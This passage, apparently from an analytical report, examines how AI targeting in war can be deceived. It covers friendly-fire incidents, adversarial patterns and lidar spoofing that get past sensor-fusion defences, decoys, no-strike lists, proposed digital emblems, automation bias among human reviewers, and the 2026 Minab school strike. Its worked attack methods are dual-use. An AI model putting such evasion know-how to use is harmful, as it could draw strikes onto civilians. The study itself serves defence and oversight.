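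Checking an aircraft by sight doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew close enough to two helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them by sight, but misidentified them and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and 26 people died.

A US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both aviators survived. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

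### Friendly fire in 2026

The United States has lost at least four fighter jets to apparent friendly fire in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026). There is no good evidence that Iranian deception caused any of the four, although Iranian pilots claim some credit for three.

Three US F-15Es were lost over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which were dealing with Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets, soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace.

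Video supports the Journal's version. It shows a fighter attacking an F-15E from close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). The F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of such a missile, which may be why one of the jets was flying straight and level when it was hit.

Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* notes that Kuwait's F/A-18s carry IFF equipment. A wrong code or a broken transponder might explain why it didn't identify the F-15Es as friendly, but at that distance the pilot could also have checked by eye. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have given bad directions and the pilot might then have "seen what he wanted to see", but thought even this barely plausible. An accidental launch could explain one loss but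 not three. Another pilot's analysis raised the possibility that the shots were deliberate, which would mean this wasn't fratricide.

In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had bombed Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait, in two F-5 jets, flying below 50 feet (15 metres) and keeping radio silence. They claimed that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis so badly that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*).

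ASL19's *The Iranian F-5 Strike in Kuwait* (2026) questions whether the raid happened as described. It argues that fifty-year-old jets would have had little chance against the air defences there, and notes that Qatari fighters shot down two more capable Iranian Su-24s on a similar mission. This makes the story less likely but doesn't disprove it, since the damage to Camp Buehring was real and a few aircraft sometimes get through.

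Even if the pilots' account is entirely true, it doesn't describe an induced false positive. Flying low and silently hides an aircraft, so it is an attempt to cause a false negative. The pilots also described a deception operation, but according to EurAsian Times' *We Flew Below 50 Feet*, it was meant to help them leave Kuwaiti airspace after the bombing. They presented the loss of the F-15Es as a lucky result of the chaos and said the explosion in the sky had confused them too.

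The fourth jet was an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The pilot ejected and was rescued. Two days later, Pitas and Lang (2026) reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that US Central Command had preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, following several Iranian drone and missile threats against ships and US forces. An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton (2026) wrote in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether they had hit it directly.

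Iran's armed forces said that another F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, but the semi-official Mehr news agency gave a different account. Neither Iran's armed forces nor Central Command attributed the mistake to deception, and the full investigation has just begun. The Pentagon has announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Abraham.

Both incidents followed Iranian drone attacks, which give crews more silent aircraft to identify and less time for each one. Sandboxx reports that Kuwait intercepted 394 Shahed-type drones in roughly the first week of the war. Such pressure could explain the crews' mistakes, but the F-15E case is odd enough that it may have another cause.

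### What an AI system would change

An informant's lie to a handler usually produces one strike. The informant has to lie again to get another, and the handler may be more suspicious by then. A pattern that makes a model misidentify an object could work on every weapon that runs the same software until somebody notices and updates the software.

Suppose an adversary shows the same disguised object to each of a deployer's 100 sentry posts. If human guards decide independently and each has a 5% chance of being fooled, about five will fire, and the chance that 20 or more will is less than one in a million. Now suppose that all the posts use one model, and the disguise has a 5% chance of working on it. In the extreme case where the disguise either always works or never does, there is a 95% chance that no post fires and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The average is five in both cases, and the adversary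 can try again with a different disguise.

Some older cases already show this kind of repetition. MI5's false reports could affect every V-1 aimed at London, because the launch crews relied on the same agents to correct their range. The two Patriot shootdowns came within ten days of each other and involved the same type of system, though nobody was trying to fool it. With a learned model, anyone who could put the right pattern in front of a camera could cause such repeated errors.

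AI can also shorten the time available to discover a mistake. Before the Galkayo strike, Puntland's forces and American drones had watched the armed group for hours, and somebody could have called Galmudug to ask whether it had men there. The Patriot crew had about a minute. An autonomous weapon might need only seconds, and a system that sends people many more targets leaves less time to check each one. The extra time in the slower cases didn't prevent the strikes, so it is useful only if somebody uses it to check.

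Faster systems can also spread errors that originate outside them. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify existing targeting failures, and that it didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An informant's lie could likewise do more damage if a military entered it into a system that searched for similar targets.

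Finally, the cause of a strike may be harder to find when an AI system is involved. After Azizabad, a court could question a man about what he had told the Americans, and after Galkayo, Galmudug's minister at least knew whom to accuse. Survivors of an attack by an AI system can't tell from the ground which software the attacker used, let alone whether an adversary had tampered with its input. Barakat lost his arm in 2019, but Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

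Outsiders usually have to rely on the military's account. A US strike on 2 February 2024 killed a young man named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. Airwars could not test that answer without the records.

Good records could make an AI error easier to explain than a human one. If the deployer keeps the original pictures, the confidence scores and the exact version of the model, investigators can rerun the model on those pictures and see whether it repeats the mistake. They can't rerun a conversation with an informant or a pilot's brief look at a target. But a repeated mistake would show only that the model was wrong. To find out whether somebody caused the mistake, investigators would also need to examine the object itself, which is difficult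 because the weapon has destroyed it.

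## Do other sensors expose the deception?

A printed pattern that makes a detector label a lorry as a missile launcher doesn't change the lorry's temperature or its radar echo, so a deployer can check the camera's report with another kind of sensor before anyone fires. This check works well against an adversary who prepared to fool only the camera, but much less well if the false target also gives the other sensor the readings a real target would, or if the two sensors are less independent than the deployer assumes.

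### One sensor pointing another

Cross-cueing means using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor to the same place. For example, a wide-area radar might detect a vehicle, and a drone might then point its camera there. This saves time because a camera that can show a vehicle in detail covers only a small area at once.

With independent confirmation, the camera searches the area without information from the radar, and the deployer compares the results afterwards. Suppose the camera's detector wrongly reports a launcher at 1% of ordinary places. If the two sensors' errors have unrelated causes, there is only a 1% chance that the camera's detector will also report a launcher at a place where the radar has wrongly reported one.

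Pointing the camera at the place doesn't change that figure, but lowering the camera's threshold there raises it. A deployer that expects a target might lower the threshold so far that the detector wrongly reports a launcher at, say, 5% of such places. Lowering it can be sensible, because a radar detection makes a target more likely. But the deployer then counts the radar's detection twice, once as a reason to accept weaker evidence from the camera and again as one of two detections that agree. If an adversary caused the radar's detection, the deployer had no good reason to expect a target.

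A cue can also narrow what other sensors are used to check. A camera used to check whether there is a vehicle at a certain place may correctly confirm that there is one without showing whether it is military. Similarly, the drones and the patrol at Galkayo confirmed only that there were armed men.

### An example with 1,000 objects

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of a second sensor. Suppose a drone's camera films 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. The detector finds 90% of the targets, or 18, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980 objects, or about 10. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets, is about 65%.

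The adversary then adds 50 doctored objects, and the detector flags 60% of them. The deployer responds by checking every flagged object with a thermal camera, which passes 90% of real targets and 5% of false ones. In the last row of the table, the adversary has also prepared for the thermal camera, and 70% of the flagged doctored objects pass the check. The fractions are long-run averages.

| Situation | Real targets reported | False targets reported | Precision |
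|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, no deception | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| Camera only, 50 doctored objects | 18 | 39.8 | 31% |
| Thermal check, doctored objects pass 5% of the time | 16.2 | 2.0 | 89% |
| Thermal check, doctored objects pass 70% of the time | 16.2 | 21.5 | 43% |

With the thermal check, the deployer's precision against an unprepared adversary is higher than it was before the deception, but against a prepared adversary more than half of the reports are still false. In both cases, the check also rejects about two of the real targets that the camera had found.

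The difference comes from how much a passed check should change the deployer's mind:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of real targets that pass ÷ share of false targets that pass)

For an ordinary false target, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, so passing the check multiplies the odds that the target is real by 18. For a doctored object that matches the thermal signature, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.70, so passing multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

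Adding one sensor that the adversary hasn't prepared for improves precision more than adding several that it has prepared for. A radar added as a third sensor, with the same 90% and 5% pass rates, would raise the precision in the last row from 43% to 93%. If the radar also passed 70% of the remaining doctored objects, precision would rise only to about 50%. In both cases, the deployer would be left with 14.6 of its 20 real targets.

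An adversary may not need to do much to reach the 70% in this example. A poster of a launcher is cold and flat, so a thermal camera or a radar should expose it easily. But a civilian lorry with a pattern on its roof has a warm engine and a large metal body, just as a launcher does. The extra sensors would correctly confirm that a heavy vehicle is there, but they would miss the camera's only mistake, which is labelling the lorry as a launcher.

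This limits how much extra sensors help against civilian and military false positives, in which the adversary wants the deployer to hit something real. Heat and radar can't distinguish a friendly tank from an enemy one of the same type, so the deployer needs an identification signal or a record of where its own tanks are. In Kwik's market town, a thermal camera would confirm that a person was standing in front of the gun. A sensor that measured the shape of the object in the person's hand would help much more, because a turtle and a rifle differ in shape.

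### False objects in lidar

Most experiments on deceiving several sensors at once involve self-driving cars, many of which combine cameras with lidar. Lidar builds a three-dimensional cloud of points by timing the return of laser pulses. These experiments show how software handles sensor data that agree or conflict, but they don't measure how often a weapon would fire at a false target.

An attacker can send false laser light to a lidar so that it registers points where there is no object. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adding a camera stops this. Three of the four programs that combined the sensors generally accepted false objects less than 5% of the time when the objects were created without regard to the camera image. The fourth, EPNET, was easier to fool, but nearly 40%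 of its detections were false even without an attack.

The researchers then designed an attack that is consistent with the camera image. A single camera shows a car's direction but can't measure its distance, so the car could be anywhere in a region that widens away from the camera, called a frustum. A frustum attack puts the false points in line with a real car but closer or further away. The camera shows a car in that direction, so the data from the two sensors seem to match.

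Hallyburton and colleagues used recorded traffic scenes to simulate more than 75 million such attacks on seven programs. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one of the attacks they tried produced a false object. A single attempt may succeed less often, because the attacker might choose a version that fails. But the attacker doesn't need to know which program the car under attack uses.

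One of the programs, Frustum PointNet, works much like cross-cueing. It finds a car in the camera picture, then searches the lidar points in that direction for exactly one car. In one example, it correctly found the real car in the picture but placed it at the false cluster of lidar points, although the real car had returned more than ten times as many points. Because the program looked for only one car, the real one disappeared from its output. In a weapon with similar software, an error like this might move the aim point from a military vehicle to a house behind it.

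Defences that look for physically impossible objects didn't help much. CARLO checks whether laser beams seem to pass through an object, but 92% to 100% of the successful frustum attacks still worked despite this check. ShadowCatcher looks for the empty shadow that a solid object leaves in the lidar data. On the programs that combined sensors, 58% to 91% of the attacks still worked against ShadowCatcher, and it wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects.

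Requiring repeated detections may not stop the attack either. In one simulation, the attacker moved the false object a little each time, and the tracking software accepted eight of ten detections over two seconds. It then predicted a collision about a second later. In another simulation, researchers fed manipulated data to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and the car made an unnecessary emergency stop.

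There is less evidence from physical tests. Hallyburton and colleagues showed with real equipment that they could place false points at chosen distances behind a car, but the attacking device and the lidar were both stationary. Nobody had fully demonstrated the aiming needed for a moving lidar. The attack also requires a real object in the right direction. A second camera some distance from the first should expose the false position, because a system can calculate distance from two viewpoints.

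An attacker who can deceive both the camera and the lidar doesn't need a real car to hide behind. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added matching false objects to the camera images and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. The software reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for vehicles and 83% for pedestrians.

Many of the false pedestrians only narrowly passed as real, though. Khan and Hasan counted any detection with a confidence score above 0.5, and half of the successful false pedestrians scored 0.56 or less. Raising the threshold to just above 0.56 would have cut the success rate to roughly 40%, but the detector would also have missed some real pedestrians.

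Khan and Hasan copied cars and pedestrians from other recorded scenes instead of building attack equipment, so the detector received almost perfect sensor data of real objects in the wrong place. A real attacker would have to time false laser pulses precisely and allow for how the receiver processes them. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, makes this point about a simulation of the same kind. It is also unclear how much the camera contributed to the result, because Khan and Hasan's software relies on PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as using only lidar.

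Some attacks work even when the sensors disagree. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors, without any laser equipment, to create false lidar objects. The camera shows nothing where the lidar registers an object. Defences often treat such a mismatch as a sign of an attack, but mismatches also occur without one. At night, for instance, a lidar can detect a dark car that a camera misses. A vehicle that ignored every object detected by only one sensor would hit some real ones, so it is hard to design a rule that safely dismisses the reflections.

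### How many signatures must match?

A weapon's designers face the same choice when they decide how many sensors must indicate a target before it fires. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler et al., 2024) describes an existing artillery shell, the SMArt 155, that finds and attacks targets without human confirmation. It uses infrared and radar sensors to assess an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match a target's. A decoy with the right shape and temperature could therefore draw an attack even if it were made of the wrong material.

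The table compares this rule with a stricter one, again using invented numbers. In this example, a real target meets each criterion 90% of the time and an ordinary object meets each 5% of the time, with the criteria independent of each other. The decoy always meets two of the criteria and meets the third 5% of the time.

| Rule | Real targets attacked | Ordinary objects attacked | Decoys attacked |
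|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three criteria | 97% | 0.7% | 100% |
| All three criteria | 73% | 0.01% | 5% |

Both rules almost never select an ordinary object. In a test without decoys, the looser rule would look clearly better because it finds many more real targets. The designers would then have little reason to choose the stricter rule, even though it would stop 95% of these decoys.

The stricter rule also makes decoys more expensive. A decoy may need only paint and an outline to fool an ordinary camera, but it needs a heat source with fuel or a battery to fool a thermal camera. To fool radar, it needs metal or a reflector that returns an echo of the right strength, and to fool a receiver that listens for radio signals, it needs a transmitter. Each part adds weight and can break down, and somebody has to switch it on and keep it running.

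The signatures also have to be consistent with each other. A real vehicle's engine cools after it stops, and its radio may transmit more before it moves. A dummy whose engine stays hot all night, or whose transmitter is 200 metres from its radar echo, may be less convincing than one with no heat source or transmitter. Some of this work can be reused, however. Maurin's company develops decoys whose software imitates tactical signatures, and copying such software to another decoy costs very little.

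An adversary may still pay the higher price of matching a thermal signature. In the example with 1,000 objects, matching it raised a doctored object's chance of passing the check from 5% to 70%. For an adversary who only wants to get false targets past the thermal camera, heating a dummy is worthwhile unless it makes the dummy more than 14 times as expensive. The heating is wasted if the deployer isn't using a thermal camera, so a deployer who keeps its choice of sensors secret can force the adversary to pay for signatures it may not need.

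### Lists of places that a force must not attack

A no-strike list contains the locations of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The deployer compares a proposed target's coordinates with the list and stops the strike if they match. Unlike another camera, this check doesn't depend on what the sensors detect, so a listed hospital's coordinates still match even if an adversary has put a pattern on the roof that makes it look like a barracks.

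The list covers only known, fixed places, so it can't protect a bus, a refugee column or a shopper carrying a turtle. It also depends on accurate coordinates, so an adversary who could falsify the drone's own position might get around it.

Suppose that 15 of the 21 doctored objects that passed the thermal check are at schools and hospitals, and that none of the real targets are. Checking against a complete list of these sites would remove all 15 and raise precision from 43% to 71%. If five of the sites were missing from the list, precision would be about 59%. An adversary who knew which sites were missing could put all of its doctored objects there, and the check would remove none of them.

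The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how an outdated record can make a civilian building look like a target, though there is no sign that anyone deceived the attackers. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, opened public entrances and painted the walls in bright colours. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used those records to produce coordinates without checking newer information.

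These findings come from news reports about a preliminary American inquiry. Four months after the strike, the US government had not formally released the findings or directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (WSB, 2026). Investigators also considered whether an AI-assisted mapping system had contributed to the error, but Just Security reports that officials thought this unlikely.

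The Minab error was in a record of targets, not in a no-strike list. A separate no-strike list with an up-to-date entry for the school could have stopped the strike, but one compiled from the same old records would have repeated the mistake, and an officer who checked both would have found no discrepancy. Commercial satellite pictures already showed a school and would have been a better check.

Software can warn people that a record is old, but somebody has to act on the warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". A stricter system could withhold coordinates until somebody had confirmed the entry against a recent image.

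Out-of-date lists can also cause false negatives. If a hospital has closed and soldiers have moved in, its old entry may protect them. An adversary might even try to trick the people who maintain the list into removing a genuine entry, for example by putting a dummy launcher in a school's yard to make them think the school has become a military site.

### An emblem that weapons could read

The red cross painted on an ambulance is meant to be seen by people, and a thermal camera or radar may not detect it. Hinck and colleagues give the example of two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, that differ mainly in a few small emblems. They propose a new emblem that a weapon's other sensors could detect.

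A hospital would continuously transmit a radio or radar signal with its position and a code. An approaching weapon would compare this position with its own, then check a database to see whether a protected facility was registered there and whether the code was authentic. Finally, it would signal an electronic tag at the hospital and break off the attack if the tag replied. Hinck and colleagues estimate that communication could begin up to 30 seconds before a missile arrived, which might also give some people time to leave the building.

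If the system worked, it could stop an attack even after an adversary had deceived every other sensor, because the hospital would still be sending its code. But the emblem could only show that something was protected. Most homes, buses and shops would have no transmitter, so programming a weapon to treat a missing code as permission to fire would be the same mistake as assuming that every aircraft without a friendly reply is hostile.

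An adversary who wanted the hospital attacked could jam its signal, or cut the weapon's link to the database so that the weapon couldn't verify the hospital's code. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring such cases to a person, but a missile may not have a working link to one in its last 30 seconds of flight. The designers would have to decide whether an unverified signal stops the attack. If it does, anybody who can imitate the signal can stop a missile. If it doesn't, an adversary can remove the hospital's protection by jamming the database link.

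Copying the emblem onto an ammunition depot would produce a false negative, and may also be perfidy under the law of war. The position check would expose a signal recorded at a hospital and replayed at a depot in another town, but might not catch one replayed next door. Hinck and colleagues also propose digital certificates like those that websites use, signed by a trusted body, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that could revoke them after misuse. A certificate is convincing only if the transmitter can prove that it holds the matching secret key, because anyone can record and repeat a fixed message.

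Even a few successful copies of the emblem could make false positives more dangerous. Hinck and colleagues note that a deployer might never learn that its drone had spared a target because of an emblem, let alone whether the emblem was genuine. A deployer that suspected widespread cheating could program its weapons to ignore the signal, which would leave real hospitals without its protection.

One part of the proposal could create a new kind of false target. Small medical teams can't carry large transmitters, and the database can't list the positions of mobile units, so Hinck and colleagues suggest putting an electronic tag on every weapon. An autonomous system would then treat people without a tag as protected. An adversary could hide a tag in a civilian lorry to mark it as armed without changing its appearance. The proposal also includes cameras and machine learning to recognise wounded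 or surrendering people, and Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial attacks on this software could provoke attacks on the people it is meant to protect.

No such emblem for weapon sensors exists yet. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes a digital emblem in development, but it marks computer systems and data to protect them from cyber operations. The project's second phase began in July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). Swissinfo reports that testing and refining the prototype will take several years, and that the emblem will also require new technical standards and changes to humanitarian law. An emblem for missiles and drones would need all of this too, plus a suitable receiver in every weapon meant to comply with it.

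## Does a human reviewer stop the strike?

A person makes the last check before most strikes, and a person who looked at the 3D-printed turtle would see a turtle. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) uses this difference between people and models to argue that people should keep control of AI-powered weapons. The title refers to an experiment in which a model labeled slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. A human operator would never take a bus for an ostrich, so the paper describes human control as a "fail-safe" against the catastrophic mistakes that a weapon relying on such a model could make.

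The argument resembles the case for a second sensor, because a check is most useful when its errors have different causes from the errors it is meant to catch. RAND's desert test gives it some support, because the printed patterns failed once the camera could no longer capture them clearly. An image sharp enough for a pattern to fool the model may therefore often be sharp enough for a person to recognise the object. Radar images are a likely exception, because even an ordinary vehicle can look like a cluster of bright spots to anyone without training.

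A human reviewer can act as a safeguard only if they see the scene itself, have time to look at it, know that somebody may have staged it, and are free to refuse the strike.

### What the reviewer can see

If Alpha had put a guard with a clear live picture in charge of each sentry gun, the guard would have seen people carrying toys home from the market. A reviewer could also recognise a civilian lorry with an adversarial pattern on its roof. Review is most useful against patterns like these because they fool only the model. Review loses most of its value if the guard sees only a map icon labelled "rifle".

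A good dummy can fool a human reviewer as well as the model, as the plastic bridge in Kosovo fooled NATO's aircrews. A reviewer with enough time might notice that a launcher never moves or that nobody brings it fuel, but has no inherent advantage over the model. A reviewer may also be unable to tell a friendly tank from an enemy one of the same type, the same limitation a thermal camera has.

A reviewer who sees only a coordinate or confidence score can't check whether the target is real. A score of 0.95 looks the same whether a real launcher or a pattern on a lorry produced it, so the reviewer can only decide whether to trust the system. Adding reviewers wouldn't help, because they would all see the same number.

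Translated text can cause the same problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which worked with Airwars on the account of an AI kill chain, gives an example from Gaza. A language model translating intercepted Arabic mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the mistake, but a reviewer who read only the translation would have had little reason to question it.

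Developers can also make a system explain its output, for example by highlighting the part of a picture that led to the label. But Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck on a road. The model still correctly labelled it a truck, but its explanation highlighted only the cloudy sky. If an adversary could instead attach a convincing explanation to a false label, the reviewer would be more likely to approve the strike. Amoroso and colleagues accept that putting a person in charge doesn't remove the danger, because an adversary can still attack the decision-support system that informs that person.

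### Time, suspicion and permission to refuse

Military AI saves time partly by reducing the number of people who look at each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. The Decoder cites reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If 20 people divided that many targets among themselves and did nothing else for a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes for each one, compared with three minutes for the fictional analyst in the kill-chain account.

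Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Khlaaf doubts this is much of a safeguard if people under time pressure simply approve what the AI recommends. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing also warned that human approval may not be enough.

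Reviewers also need a reason to look for deception. Kahn and colleagues cite a literature review that found people over-relied on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This could help an adversary, because reviewers get little practice at catching errors when a detector is almost always right.

Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then. The human analysts made mistakes about one time in six, apparently without anyone trying to fool them.

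A reviewer who spots a problem must also be able to act on it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not the operator's psychology, so training the operator to be more sceptical wouldn't solve the problem.

### Experiments on following AI advice

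Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

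In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested automation bias in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight aerial pictures one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times without finding out whether any answer was correct.

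The researchers ran the experiment with students in a laboratory and then with a broader group online.

| Result | 135 students in the laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

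The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance made little difference. Online participants changed 65% of their answers even when the adviser was a plain machine that displayed its disagreement in a text box, which is closer to what an analyst would see. In both groups, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. This is mildly encouraging for civilian false positives, because the adversary needs the reviewer to accept that a civilian is a target.

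Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people uncertain, not to imitate real target identification. By the time the robot disagreed, the marked picture was gone, so participants had to rely on memory. The results are therefore most relevant to a reviewer who receives a score or a coordinate and can't look at the scene again.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features of its wings and tail. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

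Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI may therefore make a reviewer more likely to defer to it. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which aren't automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to trust their own judgment.

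Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the visible features against a guide.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the decisions analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates are shares of all decisions, but only about half of the advice was wrong. When it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

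The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of decisions, but that figure is probably an overestimate. The cadets' total of 516 decisions is about the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Relying more on a tested system is sensible if the tests resemble the conditions in which it will operate. But if nobody tested it against deception, its good record could lead careful reviewers to trust it when an adversary has made it unreliable.

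People may not notice how much they defer to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, participants often doubted that an AI adviser understood morality, and none said they had followed it blindly. But Holbrook's participants, who said they took their task seriously, changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Deployers therefore need to measure reviewers' behavior instead of relying on their self-reports.

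In these experiments, the advice was wrong because the researchers had randomised it, not because anybody had altered an object to fool the AI, and the participants weren't analysts facing an enemy. Deception could lower or raise the error rate. People who can clearly see a turtle may reject the label "rifle" almost every time, but they may mistake a good dummy for a real target even before the AI gives any advice.

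### The school in Minab

Reviewers failed to stop the February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, even though there was no known deception. They had an outdated record that labeled the site "military", and they apparently didn't compare it with newer satellite pictures. According to The New York Times (2026), those pictures showed that the watchtowers near the school were gone and that the school had a sports field.

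At least one American analyst had noticed the changes. US intelligence recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. According to The Decoder, nobody ever saw the analyst's note.

Press accounts disagree about who or what was to blame. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Maven. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. According to Semafor, specialists can compare old and new satellite pictures in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. Without one, reviewers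 with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of fundamental targeting standards. He also said relying on outdated imagery was common. If so, the mistake at Minab may have been a common one, though its results were unusually severe.

These accounts can all be true. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. If the recommendation came from the old record, the software passed on a human error. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but he wasn't presenting the inquiry's findings. If he is right, the attack had the human approval that is supposed to be a fail-safe.

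Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网. But a Palantir spokesperson replied that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. By November, Palantir's public pitch focused on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the cause, so the account of what went wrong rests largely on unnamed officials. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guards base, according to Airwars. In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigators had nearly finished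 months earlier, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to withhold the report until after the November elections (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* says the findings had still not been released on 26 November.

An adversary could exploit the same weakness by planting a false entry in a target database. Reviewers who didn't compare a genuine but outdated record with recent pictures probably wouldn't check a false one either.

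### A second analyst who hasn't seen the label

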